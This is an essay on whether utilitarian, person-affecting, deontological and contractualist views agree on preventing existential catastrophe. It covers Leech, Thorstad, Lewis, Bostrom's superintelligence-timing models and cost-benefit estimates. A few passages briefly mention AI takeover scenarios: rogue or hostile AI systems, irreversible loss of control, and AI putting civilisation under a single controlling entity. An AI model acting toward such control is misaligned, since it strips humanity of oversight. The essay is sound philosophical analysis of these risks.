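# Existential Risk as Common Cause: Do Many Moral Views Agree on Preventing Catastrophe?

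## Leech's argument and the step from "good" to "most important"

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently and drastically destroying humanity's potential. The usual examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics and artificial intelligence beyond human control. Extinction here means premature extinction. Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, if only through the heat death of the universe, and that this is not a catastrophe in any sense relevant to decisions.

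The best-known case for putting existential risks first comes from utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible and expect most of it to lie in the future. Gavin Leech argued, with qualifications, that people with quite different values should agree. His post, *Existential risk as common cause*, appeared in December 2018 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as they can.

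Leech's example is someone who thinks that art is the only thing that makes life worth living. Such a person might spend their days in galleries, or earn money to support artists, or campaign for public arts funding. But nobody makes or enjoys art if everyone is dead. For this person art is a terminal good, something valued for its own sake and not as a means to something else, and Leech's argument works for any terminal good X:

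1. X is good in itself.
2. The extinction of life would destroy X and prevent any more of it.
3. So it is good to reduce existential risk, if only to keep X possible.

To show how many values the argument covers, Leech borrows a list of well over a hundred from the researcher Caspar Oesterheld. It includes friendship, justice, knowledge and wisdom, but also punctuality, obedience, idolatry and social parasitism. The argument applies even to the odd entries, since someone who cares only about punctuality still needs there to be people who can be punctual.

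Leech claims that the argument holds across different goals, but only within consequentialism, the view that acts are right or wrong according to how good their outcomes are. Kantians, Aristotelians and some religious believers are exempt from it because they honour values in their own conduct and need not promote them in the world.

Leech also exempts egoists, though he notes Samuel Scheffler's argument that even they should care. He exempts "parochialists", who put the people close to them above any number of distant others, and nihilists, who think that nothing is good or bad. People who think life is bad on balance have no reason to prolong it, although a deep ecologist who would welcome the end of humanity must still work against anything that would end all life. People who fear a future full of suffering more than they fear no future may work on preventing that instead. Leech also exempts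 anyone who refuses to use probabilities in moral decisions, anyone who thinks we need only a sufficient amount of a good rather than as much as possible, and anyone well over 99% sure that nobody can affect whether humanity dies out. He is undecided about person-affecting views, which count only people who exist or will exist anyway. He had meant to exempt them, but then reasoned that a 1% chance of extinction within a lifetime might be enough to include them.

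Leech gave the argument 70% confidence. When a reader asked what the number meant, he replied that it was an intuitive guess at the chance that all the premises and exemptions are true. That is high for a conjunction of so many claims. Leech called the argument an old one whose source he could not find. Nick Bostrom had already extended the point beyond utilitarian values in 2003. Leech also warned that this kind of convergence is often suspicious when people are persuading themselves or others.

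One reader objected that the same reasoning, applied to a bad such as suffering or racism, recommends extinction, because extinction would end that too. Leech answered that few people have the absence of a bad as their primary value, while almost everyone values some good. Another reader replied that people agree more about bads than about goods, so the conclusion depends on how much weight each gets, and Leech accepted this. The argument therefore needs a premise missing from its three lines, that the future will contain more of what a person values than of what they deplore.

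### From good to most important

Leech himself says it is hardly a revelation that the end of the world is bad from many points of view. The interesting claim is that reducing existential risk is the most important thing to do. This requires extinction to be fairly likely, fairly soon, and something people can help to prevent. Leech is not confident about either the danger or the remedy, but he thinks there are good reasons to worry on these counts. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) interviewed in *#72* of the 80,000 Hours podcast, put the chance of existential catastrophe this century at about one in six.

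Leech's main reason for moving from "good" to "most important" is that one lifetime spent promoting a good directly is unlikely to outweigh all its future instances. This is the wrong comparison, because an art lover who turns to existential risk only slightly raises the chance of all that future art. The right measure is expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value times its probability. We should therefore compare the art a person can bring about directly with the whole of future art multiplied by the change that person can make to its probability. The amount of future art may be enormous, but the change in probability is minute, and we can't work out their product from the size of the future alone.

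Leech at first exempted people who are well over 99% confident that extinction will not happen. He removed this exemption within days of publication because of Ord's argument about the hazard rate, the chance of extinction in each period. If extinction is very unlikely in any one century, humanity can expect a very long future, so there is more to lose.

A commenter gave a different reason not to work on existential risk, arguing that the risk is below 1% because other people are competent to handle it. Leech conceded that this "neatly sidesteps" Ord's argument. It does so because it is really a claim about how little one more person would contribute.

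### What a cut in risk is worth

The model behind Ord's argument supports reducing existential risk less strongly than it seems to. Ord (2014), in *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction*, describes the value of reducing risk in this model as "large, but not overwhelming", and David Thorstad (2023) works out why in *High risk, low reward*.

Suppose each century humanity survives is worth v, and the risk of extinction in each century is r. The chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)^i. Multiplying each of these chances by v and summing over all future centuries gives the expected value of the future, v(1 − r)/r. At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth 4v. At 0.1%, it is worth 999v.

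If someone cuts this century's risk, and no other century's, by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, the expected value of the future becomes v(1 − (1 − f)r)/r. The gain over the old value is fv, which doesn't depend on the level of risk r.

If r = 20% and f = 1%, the risk falls from 20% to 19.8%, which adds 0.2 percentage points to the chance of surviving the century. Survival is worth 5v, counting this century and an expected four more, so the gain is 0.2% of 5v, or 0.01v. If the risk were 0.1%, the same proportional cut would add only 1/200 as much to the chance of survival, but survival would be worth 200 times as much, so the gain would still be 0.01v.

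So Leech was right to drop the exemption for people who think extinction unlikely, since on this model they gain exactly as much from a proportional cut in the risk as the pessimists do. But both groups need a further argument to get to "most important". For the art lover, a 1% cut is worth 0.01v, or a year of all the world's art, which is more than any patron could hope to fund. But nobody acting alone cuts the risk by 1%. Thorstad's own example is a cut of one trillionth, which is worth about three thousandths of a second of the world's art, so the art lover might do better to pay for a single concert.

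Thorstad tries several ways of making the gain bigger. If the risk is 20% per century, cutting this century's risk by 10% is worth half a century when value grows linearly with time and 4.5 centuries when it grows with the square of time. Cutting the risk by 10% in every future century yields only five-ninths of a century, because the remaining 18% risk per century soon ends humanity anyway.

Real projects also tend to work on one danger at a time, which leaves the others in place. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applies this to a published estimate for a $250 billion biosecurity programme that would cut biological risk by 1%. The estimate's most favourable model put the cost at 12.5 cents to $5 per year of life saved. If total risk is 20% per century and only this century's reduction is counted, the cost rises to between $250 and $1,000,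 compared with Thorstad's benchmark of about $100 for the best global health charities.

### Whether the risk will fall

Reducing the risk is worth far more if the present danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan called the present a "time of perils", in which humanity has gained the power to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control that power. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every century after. Getting through this century is then worth about 1,000v instead of 5v. The same 1% cut still adds 0.2 percentage points to the chance of survival, but it now gains about 2v, which is 200 times as much as before.

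The result depends heavily on how long the danger lasts and how far it falls afterwards. These are Thorstad's figures for a 10% cut in this century's risk, with the risk at 20% for as long as the perilous period lasts:

| Risk per century afterwards | 2 perilous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
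| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. It makes sense for the first to spend almost everything on surviving. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time they have.

Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that a period of such high risk cannot last more than a handful of centuries, because humanity will either reduce the risk or fail to survive. That is true, but it is not evidence that humanity will reduce the risk. Ord's positive reason for expecting a steep fall in risk is that humanity may grow wiser, as a child does, and acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad finds this reason weak. He estimates that even perfect unity would make nations care at most about twenty times as much about existential risk as they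 do now, since several of them already contain a twentieth of the world's people.

Leopold Aschenbrenner makes a better argument, using an economic model in which societies spend more on safety as they grow richer. They do so because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, and under some conditions the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that consumption drives the risk in this model, whereas the dangers that worry pessimists most, engineered pandemics and AI, come from technology. Safety technology can be dangerous too, since a device for pushing asteroids away from Earth could also push them towards it. The model also assumes that societies spend their resources optimally, which they have not done so far.

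Settling other planets would protect against asteroids and volcanoes. But Ord estimates the combined natural risk this century at one in ten thousand, so removing it would barely change the total existential risk. A hostile superintelligence or an engineered plague could probably reach Mars as well.

Thorstad sets aside, as too large for the paper, the argument that advanced AI might itself end the dangerous period, for instance by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage the risks. This is a serious gap, because pessimists attribute so much of the danger to AI. Readers of the forum post *The discount rate is not zero* disagreed about the argument. One thought that hostile AI systems could keep the risk of extinction at 1–5% per century even after someone had built a safe system. Another replied that once safe systems had spread through the solar system, a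 rogue one would have no resources to grow.

None of these arguments proves that the risk will fall, but someone who goes by expected value does not need proof. If there is a one-in-ten chance that risk falls to 0.1% after this century, and a nine-in-ten chance that it stays at 20%, the 1% cut is worth about 0.21v, still some twenty times the constant-risk figure. A commenter on *Existential risk*, a forum post about the constant-risk model, made the underlying point that most of the expected value lies in histories where a dangerous period gives way to lasting safety. One would have to be nearly certain that no such fall is coming to bring the value back down to Thorstad's level, and Thorstad's objections do not justify that. They do make the case depend on a speculative scenario, which will bother anyone who distrusts small chances of vast gains.

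### Rivals to preventing extinction

All of this treats extinction as special because it is permanent. People usually assume that humanity would recover from a lesser catastrophe, but Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, doubt it. They grant that a good life counts equally whenever someone lives it, and that most such lives lie in the far future. Then they rank dangers by a ratio: the percentage of all present and future lives that would be lost in a catastrophe, divided by the percentage of present lives that would be lost. They reason that governments, which care mainly about people now alive, already spend money until an extra dollar does equal good against every danger. Someone with a longer view then need only ask which losses last. Extinction scores exactly 1. If humanity recovers from every other catastrophe, the others all score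 less than 1 and extinction ranks first.

Recovery depends on how many children the survivors have. In Malthus's model, where natural resources limit the population, survivors have more resources each and so have larger families until the population recovers. But economists widely regard that model as irrelevant to modern societies, where people have had fewer children as they grew richer. If social norms set family size, a population that loses half its people stays half as large as it would have been. In the Barro-Becker model, the standard economic account of modern fertility, a shortage of workers raises wages, so parents give up more income when they spend time on children, and the original loss can grow. Alexandrie and Eden calculate that this happens for losses above about 13%.

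The firmest result concerns disasters that destroy people and capital together. If a nuclear war kills half the population and wrecks half the factories, each survivor has as much capital to work with as before. Wages therefore stay the same, and in these models the number of children per family does too. The population permanently stays at half of what it would have been, so preventing such a war scores 1, the same as preventing extinction.

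Alexandrie and Eden construct a rival charity. Saving a life with bed nets costs about $5,000, and giving the person saved an average share of the world's capital costs another $40,000. If the resulting increase in population lasts, and the future holds 10^24 lives, $100 spent this way adds about 2.75 × 10^11 lives. A published estimate for $100 spent on biosecurity, also assuming 10^24 future lives, is 2 × 10^8 lives. Alexandrie and Eden warn against taking their figure literally, since it requires today's fertility patterns to hold indefinitely. The ranking also depends on governments already spending sensibly on every danger. If they spend less on extinction risks than the interests of people now alive would justify, as many who work on these risks believe, the comparison understates what extra money could do there.

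The finding weakens Leech's argument only a little. A war that permanently halved the population would presumably also be a great loss to people who value art or friendship, so they could still have a common cause, though it would be broader than preventing extinction.

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, raises a harder problem with the example of a world government that would remove a 1% risk of extinction this century but make every later century 5% worse by reducing diversity and entrenching authoritarian control. Anyone who considered only existential risk would vote for this government, even though it would do more harm than good. The paper argues more generally that decisions made this century may fix values, institutions and the division of power for a very long time, and that influencing those decisions could matter as much as survival.

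This is awkward for a list of a hundred different goods, because survival doesn't guarantee any of them, even though extinction would end them all. An art lover gains nothing from a long future without art, and may do better to work for a future that values art than to make survival slightly more likely. Someone who loves obedience can reason the same way, and the two then become opponents. Still, a participant in a discussion at the *Existential Choices Symposium* (2025) suggested that preventing extinction is easier than steering the values of the far future because it attracts a broader coalition. But that broader support also makes it less neglected, so each additional person can contribute less.

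### Working without feedback

In the comments, Leech raised an objection that was missing from the post and that he thought was decisive for many effective altruists. It comes from Jeff Kaufman, a longtime donor to poverty charities. In *Thoughts on Existential Risk* (2018), Kaufman agrees that future people matter and that there could be a great many of them. But he doubts whether we can make progress without good feedback, and asks "how can we know if what we're doing is helping"? Someone trying to prevent an event that has never happened has no measure comparable to the malaria deaths that a bed net charity can count.

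Leech took this objection very seriously and said it was why he worked on the machine-learning side of AI safety. He also wondered whether it might come down to a bad kind of risk aversion, and was not sure. The objection doesn't have to rest on risk aversion, because even a person with none needs to know whether f is above zero, and an effort that goes wrong can make it negative. Leech's choice of field is the better answer, but only a partial one. Experiments can show whether a technique changes how an AI system behaves, but not how much it changes the chance of extinction. Without some estimate of that change, an art lover cannot tell whether the money would have done more for art in a gallery.

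## Views that count only people who exist anyway

A person-affecting view counts only the wellbeing of people who exist or who will exist whatever we do. Making those people happier is good, but creating extra happy people adds no value. Many find this natural, since a couple who decide not to have children have not harmed the children they might have had. On the total view, an outcome is better the more wellbeing it contains, including that of people who would not otherwise exist.

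The usual case for preventing extinction relies heavily on the total view. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimates that our local supercluster of galaxies could hold 10^23 human beings at once. On a person-affecting view, it is no loss if these possible people never exist, and extinction is bad only for its effects on actual lives. The remaining harm is the early death of everyone alive, about 8 billion people.

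Some versions of the view count only people alive now, while others also count future people who will exist whatever we do. On the broader versions, someone who buries a bomb with a thousand-year timer still does wrong. The distinction makes little difference in practice, because any large project changes who conceives children and when, and therefore which people are born. Bostrom concludes that our actions will typically make no particular future person better or worse off.

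Two further beliefs can remove what is left of the case. The first is that creating a miserable person is bad but creating a happy one is not good. For people who believe this, a long future can only count against survival, and they have to weigh its misery against the deaths of people now living. The second is the Epicurean belief that death is not bad for the person who dies. A commenter under Leech's post noted that Epicureans should probably put improving wellbeing first. The estimates below assume that death is bad because of the years of life it takes away.

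Leech tentatively sets a threshold of a 1% chance of extinction within 80 years, above which people with person-affecting views "probably have to act too". A 1% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. But whether these people should put extinction first depends on how many of those deaths their money could prevent.

### The price of a year of life

In 2018, Gregory Lewis roughly estimated the cost of saving a year of life by reducing extinction risk. The world had 7.6 billion people, with a mean age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5 years. If everyone died tomorrow, they would lose an average of 32.5 years each, or 247 billion years in total. Lewis assumed a 1% risk of extinction over the century, or 0.01% a year, and a project costing $1 billion a year that cuts the annual risk by a hundredth. Each year of the project would then lower the chance of extinction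 by one in a million, saving an expected 247,000 years of life at about $4,000 per year of life.

Lewis used ranges for the uncertain quantities, and the averages are slightly higher, at 1.3 in a million and 330,000 years. These averages give a cost of about $3,000 per year of life, but the mean cost in Lewis's results is $9,200, within a range of $1,500 to $26,000.

The mean is higher because an average of costs gives great weight to the cases where the project achieves little. If $1 billion is equally likely to save 100,000 years or 560,000, the expected saving is 330,000 years, at about $3,000 each. But a year costs $10,000 in the bad case and about $1,800 in the good one, which average $5,900. Someone who goes by expected value should use the $3,000 figure, because it is based on the expected number of years saved.

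Lewis concluded that reducing extinction risk is good value on person-affecting views, but probably not the best. It is better value than the extra healthcare rich countries pay for, but worse than the best global health charities. In a comment on Leech's post, Michael Plant put the cost at about $100,000 per life saved on Lewis's model, against $3,500 for malaria nets. (Plant's figure matches a cost of $3,000 per year of life for 32.5 years. At $9,200 per year, it would be almost $300,000.) Nets mostly save young children, who have more years ahead of them, so the gap is wider if we count years of life saved. Plant added that the comparison covers only money, and that someone might still do more good with a career in reducing existential risk. Leech called it a good point.

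The model omits one large benefit. Work against engineered pandemics would also help prevent those that kill 100 million people but don't wipe out humanity, and these are far more likely than extinction.

### What the risk from AI changes

Ord's point that a low risk leaves a longer future to protect does not apply for someone who counts only people alive today. For them, if the risk is ten times lower, cutting it by 1% saves a tenth as many people.

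The comparison therefore depends heavily on how pessimistic one is about AI. If we keep Lewis's other assumptions, the project beats malaria nets at Plant's prices only when the risk is about 28 times higher than Lewis supposed, which means roughly a 20% chance of extinction in 80 years. This is far above Leech's 1%.

Cost estimates for AI look much better. In reply to Plant, another commenter cited a figure of $3 to $1,000 per life saved in the present generation. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours once guessed that an extra $100 million a year would cut the risk from AI by 1%. If that takes thirty years of spending and the risk is 10%, then $3 billion saves an expected 8 million people, at $375 each. The same calculation for the $250 billion biosecurity programme that Thorstad examined, with Ord's 3% risk from engineered pandemics, gives $104,000 each. The AI figure is nearly 300 times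 lower, mostly because of the assumed cost of a 1% cut in risk, which nobody has measured.

Estimates of the risk from AI vary widely. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) puts typical median forecasts of human extinction at around 5%, and reports that between 38% and 51% of more than 2,700 researchers see at least a 10% chance of some catastrophic outcome. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes estimates of catastrophe of 20% from Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, and 10–25% from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports that in September 2026 a safety researcher at Anthropic put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within ten years at more than 10%. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's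 human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

These numbers do not all describe the same event. Humanity could permanently lose control of its future while most people lived on, and a person-affecting view counts that only to the extent that it harms those people. But the range is wide enough to change the answer. A 5% risk of extinction spread over fifty years is ten times Lewis's annual figure, so saving a life would cost about $10,000, still more than with malaria nets. A 10% risk within ten years is a hundred times his figure and lowers the cost to about $1,000, less than with nets. However, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that poverty and global health become relatively more attractive if the leading arguments for AI catastrophe are weak.

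So a person-affecting donor has good reason to put AI first if they believe the most alarming forecasts and think money can reduce the danger at roughly Lewis's price, but probably not if they accept the median forecast.

### What governments should pay

Governments pay far more to save a life than a malaria charity does, so an intervention can fail Plant's comparison and still be well worth public money. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply the cost-benefit test that US agencies already use for road safety and pollution. They consider disasters that kill at least 5 billion people, and start from Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. Together these give a 17% risk over the century, or about 1.85% per decade. Since such a disaster would kill at least five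 in nine people, each American has about a 1% chance of dying in one over the next decade, which is ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

Shulman and Thornley then propose measures including better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, and research on AI safety. They expect these to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to reduce the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. That reduction would save an expected 181,500 American lives. At $7 million each, the lowest value that the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, it is still $646 billion, of which $517 billion goes to Americans alive today.

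The paper concludes that the case for spending much more on preventing catastrophes does not depend on longtermism, here the view that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. It gives 0.5 percentage points as a better guess for the reduction in risk, which would make the benefits more than five times the costs.

The estimate of 0.1 percentage points is the weakest number. They support it by imagining many worlds that fit our evidence about this one and asking whether the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They find this plausible, and the bar is low, but their estimate is still a judgement rather than a measurement. Part of the case does not depend on it. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion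 a year, more than the proposed pandemic measures cost.

The same figures support Lewis's verdict. If we count everyone in the world, a 0.1-point reduction saves an expected 5 million people, at a cost of $80,000 each. A 0.5-point reduction lowers the cost to $16,000 each. Either is a bargain for the US government, though malaria nets save lives more cheaply.

If Shulman and Thornley are right, governments spend less on these dangers than the interests of living people justify, contrary to the assumption behind Alexandrie and Eden's ranking. People who disagree about the value of future generations could then campaign for the same policies, at least until governments spent as much as those interests justify. After that, they would disagree about projects such as refuges, which would help survivors rebuild civilisation but save very few people alive today.

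### Safety against speed

The disagreement is greater over advanced AI, because AI might also save the lives of people now living. Bostrom noted this conflict in 2003. On the total view, almost any delay is worth accepting for safety. Galaxies last for billions of years, so reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

Someone who counts only people alive now cannot wait long for the settlement of space. If none of these people will live to enjoy it, extinction would deprive each of them of about 40 years of life, and Bostrom places that loss in the same broad range as poverty and disease. But he thought it unreasonable to put the chance of a breakthrough in our lifetimes, such as a cure for ageing, below 1%. With such a breakthrough, people now alive might live enormously long and good lives, which they could lose through extinction or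 by dying before the breakthrough came. A person-affecting utilitarian therefore has to weigh reducing the risk of extinction against reaching the breakthrough sooner.

More than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems (Sandle 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how delaying superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, would affect the life expectancy of people alive today. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, since about 170,000 people die every day.

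In the simplest model, the choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left. If they survive the launch, medicine keeps their yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives them a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or when x is below about 97%. This cut-off depends on the 1,400-year figure, and would fall to 33% if superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy to only 60 years.

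Few people would choose a 97% risk if they could wait for a lower one. Bostrom's next model therefore lets the risk fall by a constant fraction each year as safety research advances. Waiting has a price, because people have a yearly death rate of 2.5% in the meantime. If p is the risk today, r the rate at which it falls, m₀ the present death rate and m₁ the rate after a successful launch, the delay that maximises life expectancy is

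t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. It produces these delays:

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk today 20% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | 31 years |
| 5% | none | 9 years | 21 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9 years | 15 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4 years | 5 years |

When the risk falls slowly, waiting often reduces it too little to justify the deaths in the meantime, and when it falls fast, only a short wait is needed. At rates in between, waiting is worthwhile until another year would save fewer lives through greater safety than would be lost to ordinary deaths. If the risk falls by 10% a year, that point comes when it is still about 19%. Someone who holds the total view would strongly object to launching then, because on that view each further percentage point of risk reduction is worth millions of years of delay.

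The wait lengthens if people value their first extra decades more than their thousandth year, or if they care less about the distant future, though such impatience can favour an earlier launch if life after superintelligence is much better than life now. A coming cure for ageing from another source could justify waiting decades. Giving priority to the old, the sick and the poor shortens the wait, because they have the least to lose or the least time. Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. He therefore favours being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly until the system exists and then pausing, often for months or a few years, before deploying it fully.

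Critics objected to nearly every part of this argument. Some pointed out that the choice leaves out cryonics and fates worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. Others doubted that everyone would get the 1,400 years. One reader noticed that the simplest model gives the same value to a 97% chance of killing everyone as to killing 97% of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years, which almost anybody would find monstrous. Bostrom replied that the model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not that such a risk is acceptable. He added that killing people at random may differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the numbers match.

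In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom objects that Bostrom's analysis ignores what living people want. He says most would refuse a large risk of extinction in exchange for a thousand years of life, and many care about generations not yet born. He thinks nobody should launch superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and finds it shocking that Bostrom never mentions consent. Bostrom does discuss concern for others. He argues that people's love for their children and their love for their parents roughly cancel out, but this covers only relatives who are alive now.

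This objection works even within a person-affecting view. Such a view counts only existing people, but it can count their wishes as well as their years of life, and they may wish for humanity to go on. Another reader tested how much this matters by supposing that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay then grows from nine years to nearly twenty, and the risk at launch drops from 19% to 6%. A fairly modest concern for posterity therefore removes two-thirds of the risk that remains at launch in the original calculation.

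Haggstrom also accuses Bostrom of making a bold case for haste while being ready to retreat to the modest claim that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Bostrom does state the restriction to existing people in the paper's subtitle and abstract, and says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He also warns that a badly designed pause could shift the work to less careful developers or become a permanent ban. In his replies to readers, he said that he would not defend the person-affecting stance as correct or endorse it all things considered. He regards it as one possible component of a more complex ethics, or as one group in a moral parliament, where different moral views bargain over what to do.

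## Duty, virtue and special ties

The total view and person-affecting views differ on whose wellbeing counts, but their defenders usually agree that we should judge acts by their results. Many people instead think morality is mainly about doing one's duty, having a good character or standing by particular people. Leech exempts most of them from his argument, using the philosopher Philip Pettit's distinction between honouring a value and promoting it.

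Suppose you value honesty, and one lie of yours would stop five other people from lying. If you honour honesty, you refuse to lie because you must be honest yourself, whereas if you promote it, you tell the lie because you want as much honesty as possible. Extinction would end all honesty, which gives someone who promotes it a reason to prevent extinction, but someone who only honours it can do so just by being honest while they live. Leech thinks this means that Kantians, who hold that some duties bind us whatever the results, and Aristotelians, who ask what a person of good character would do, need not try to prevent extinction, unless doing so is itself a duty or a virtue, or falls under one such as generosity.

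Pummer (2015), in *Moral Agreement on Saving the World*, argues that any minimally plausible deontology or virtue ethics gives us very strong reasons to reduce existential risk, at least when doing so does not significantly harm others or damage our own character. Deontologists believe that duties and rights limit what we may do for the sake of good results, but they accept that results matter too. Pummer cites John Rawls, himself a critic of utilitarianism, who wrote that a doctrine which ignored consequences would "simply be irrational, crazy". He infers that a plausible version of either view must include some concern for promoting the good impartially.

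Leech replied in a footnote that he could not see how such views could include promotion without really being rule-utilitarianism, which justifies rules by how much wellbeing they would produce if people generally adopted them. This reply fails because deontologists need not justify every duty by its results. W. D. Ross treated helping others and keeping promises as separate basic duties, and even Kant thought we have a duty to help others.

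Pummer's conclusion is still stronger than his premise. A duty to help others usually leaves people some choice about whom to help and how much, so a Kantian might fulfil it by paying for malaria nets. Some deontologists also deny that small benefits to many people can add up to outweigh a large benefit to one. Pummer told readers in his replies that he was claiming reducing existential risk is "merely" very important on all these views. He left open how it compares with other things we could do, so he does not support Leech's further claim that it is "most important".

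### Who could complain about extinction?

Contractualists, following T. M. Scanlon, hold that an act is right if it is allowed by a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. People may reject a principle because of what it would do to them, but not because it would make the world worse overall.

Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, considers four reasons extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise people psychologically. She argues that contractualists can accept only the last two. On this view, a war that killed everyone would wrong its victims, but extinction would wrong nobody if it happened because everyone freely and contentedly chose not to have children. Contractualists therefore have a duty not to cause extinction by violence,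 and a reason to prevent it for the sake of people who would suffer from it.

Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, object that Finneron-Burns assumes that people who never exist cannot be harmed by their nonexistence. They argue that her moral theory does not require this assumption, and that possible people could have a claim to be brought into existence. If so, a couple who decide against having children would seem to owe a justification to the children they might have had, although the couple's own reasons could still outweigh the claim.

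Winning this dispute might not help much. In *Longtermism and aggregation*, Curran (2025) grants that future people can have the same complaints as people alive now, and asks how strong those complaints are. In her example, a philanthropist can either pay to treat ten patients who will otherwise certainly die or fund AI security research. The research would halve a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe that would kill 100 million people, saving an expected 50 lives. But each of the 100 million gains only a one-in-two-million better chance of survival, while treatment would almost certainly save each patient.

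Curran uses another case to explain why we should not simply add up the small gains. A bystander can stop a train before it runs over an unconscious man, but this will make the passengers late. It seems she must stop it however many passengers there are, since none of them suffers the sum of all the delays. Some philosophers allow adding when the smaller harms are serious enough, so that saving ten people from paralysis can outweigh saving one from death. Curran argues that a tiny risk of death is not serious enough. If you see a child choking across the road, you must cross to help, even at a tiny risk that a car will kill you. So a complaint about such a risk cannot count against the claim of someone who is almost certain to die.

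We could instead consider the people who would actually die, whoever they turn out to be. If the 100 million risks were independent, the research would save about fifty people, whose complaints would be as strong as the patients'. But with a catastrophic risk, either everyone dies or no one does, and Arthur can be almost certain that the research will make no difference to anybody. Curran therefore discounts each of the 100 million complaints by 99.99995%.

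This reasoning has awkward consequences in other cases. Suppose a volcano has a 0.05% chance of killing all 10 million people in a city, and an engineering project would remove the danger. The project saves an expected 5,000 lives, but by the same reasoning a government should spend the money on treating one dying patient instead. In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran agrees that this is hard to accept. She replies that evacuation plans and earthquake-resistant buildings reliably save lives when disaster strikes, and that disasters are common enough for a long programme of these measures to be almost certain to save someone. She thinks we can't be as confident in our ability to affect the far future. She admits that her reply has gaps. A programme with a 70% chance of saving lives would still lose to a certain rescue unless some adding is allowed, and a useless project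 could be justified by including it in a successful programme.

Curran's argument depends on how much an action changes the risk, so it is much weaker when the change is large and near-term. Suppose a treaty cut the chance that AI kills everyone in the next few decades from 10% to 5%. Few people think a stranger must run a 5% risk of death to save a choking child, so by Curran's test each person's complaint is serious enough to count. Someone who refuses to add up different people's complaints would still treat the dying patient first, but someone who allows adding up serious ones could put the treaty first.

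No private donor can change the risk that much. The forum post *If Contractualism, Then AMF* (Against Malaria Foundation) proposes that contractualist donors should address as many claims as possible per dollar, weighting each claim by how much the person stands to gain. On this measure, existential risk is not the priority.

All these cases are about whom to rescue, but people can also create risks. If a company builds an AI system with a 10% chance of killing everyone, each living person has a strong complaint against the company, whether or not complaints can be added together across people. Contractualists therefore have a much firmer objection to causing an existential risk than to neglecting one.

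Curran thinks a plausible moral theory should require us to stop the train and also permit us to work on catastrophic risks, but that there may be no theory that consistently does both.

### The value of humanity itself

Complaints from individuals leave out something that many people find terrible about extinction. Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, but others will outlive them. In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) explores the idea that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, as a great work of art may be. On this view, the right response is to sustain humanity, which does not require creating as many happy people as possible.

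This gives us a reason to prevent extinction even if creating happy people adds no value. It also makes extinction special in a way that Alexandrie and Eden's comparison of catastrophes does not, since a war that permanently halved the population would leave humanity in existence. But the reason does not grow with the number of future lives, so we cannot multiply it by 10^24 to show that it outweighs everything else. Frick's reason could be very strong, but we would still have to weigh it against saving people now, much as a city might weigh preserving a cathedral against building a hospital.

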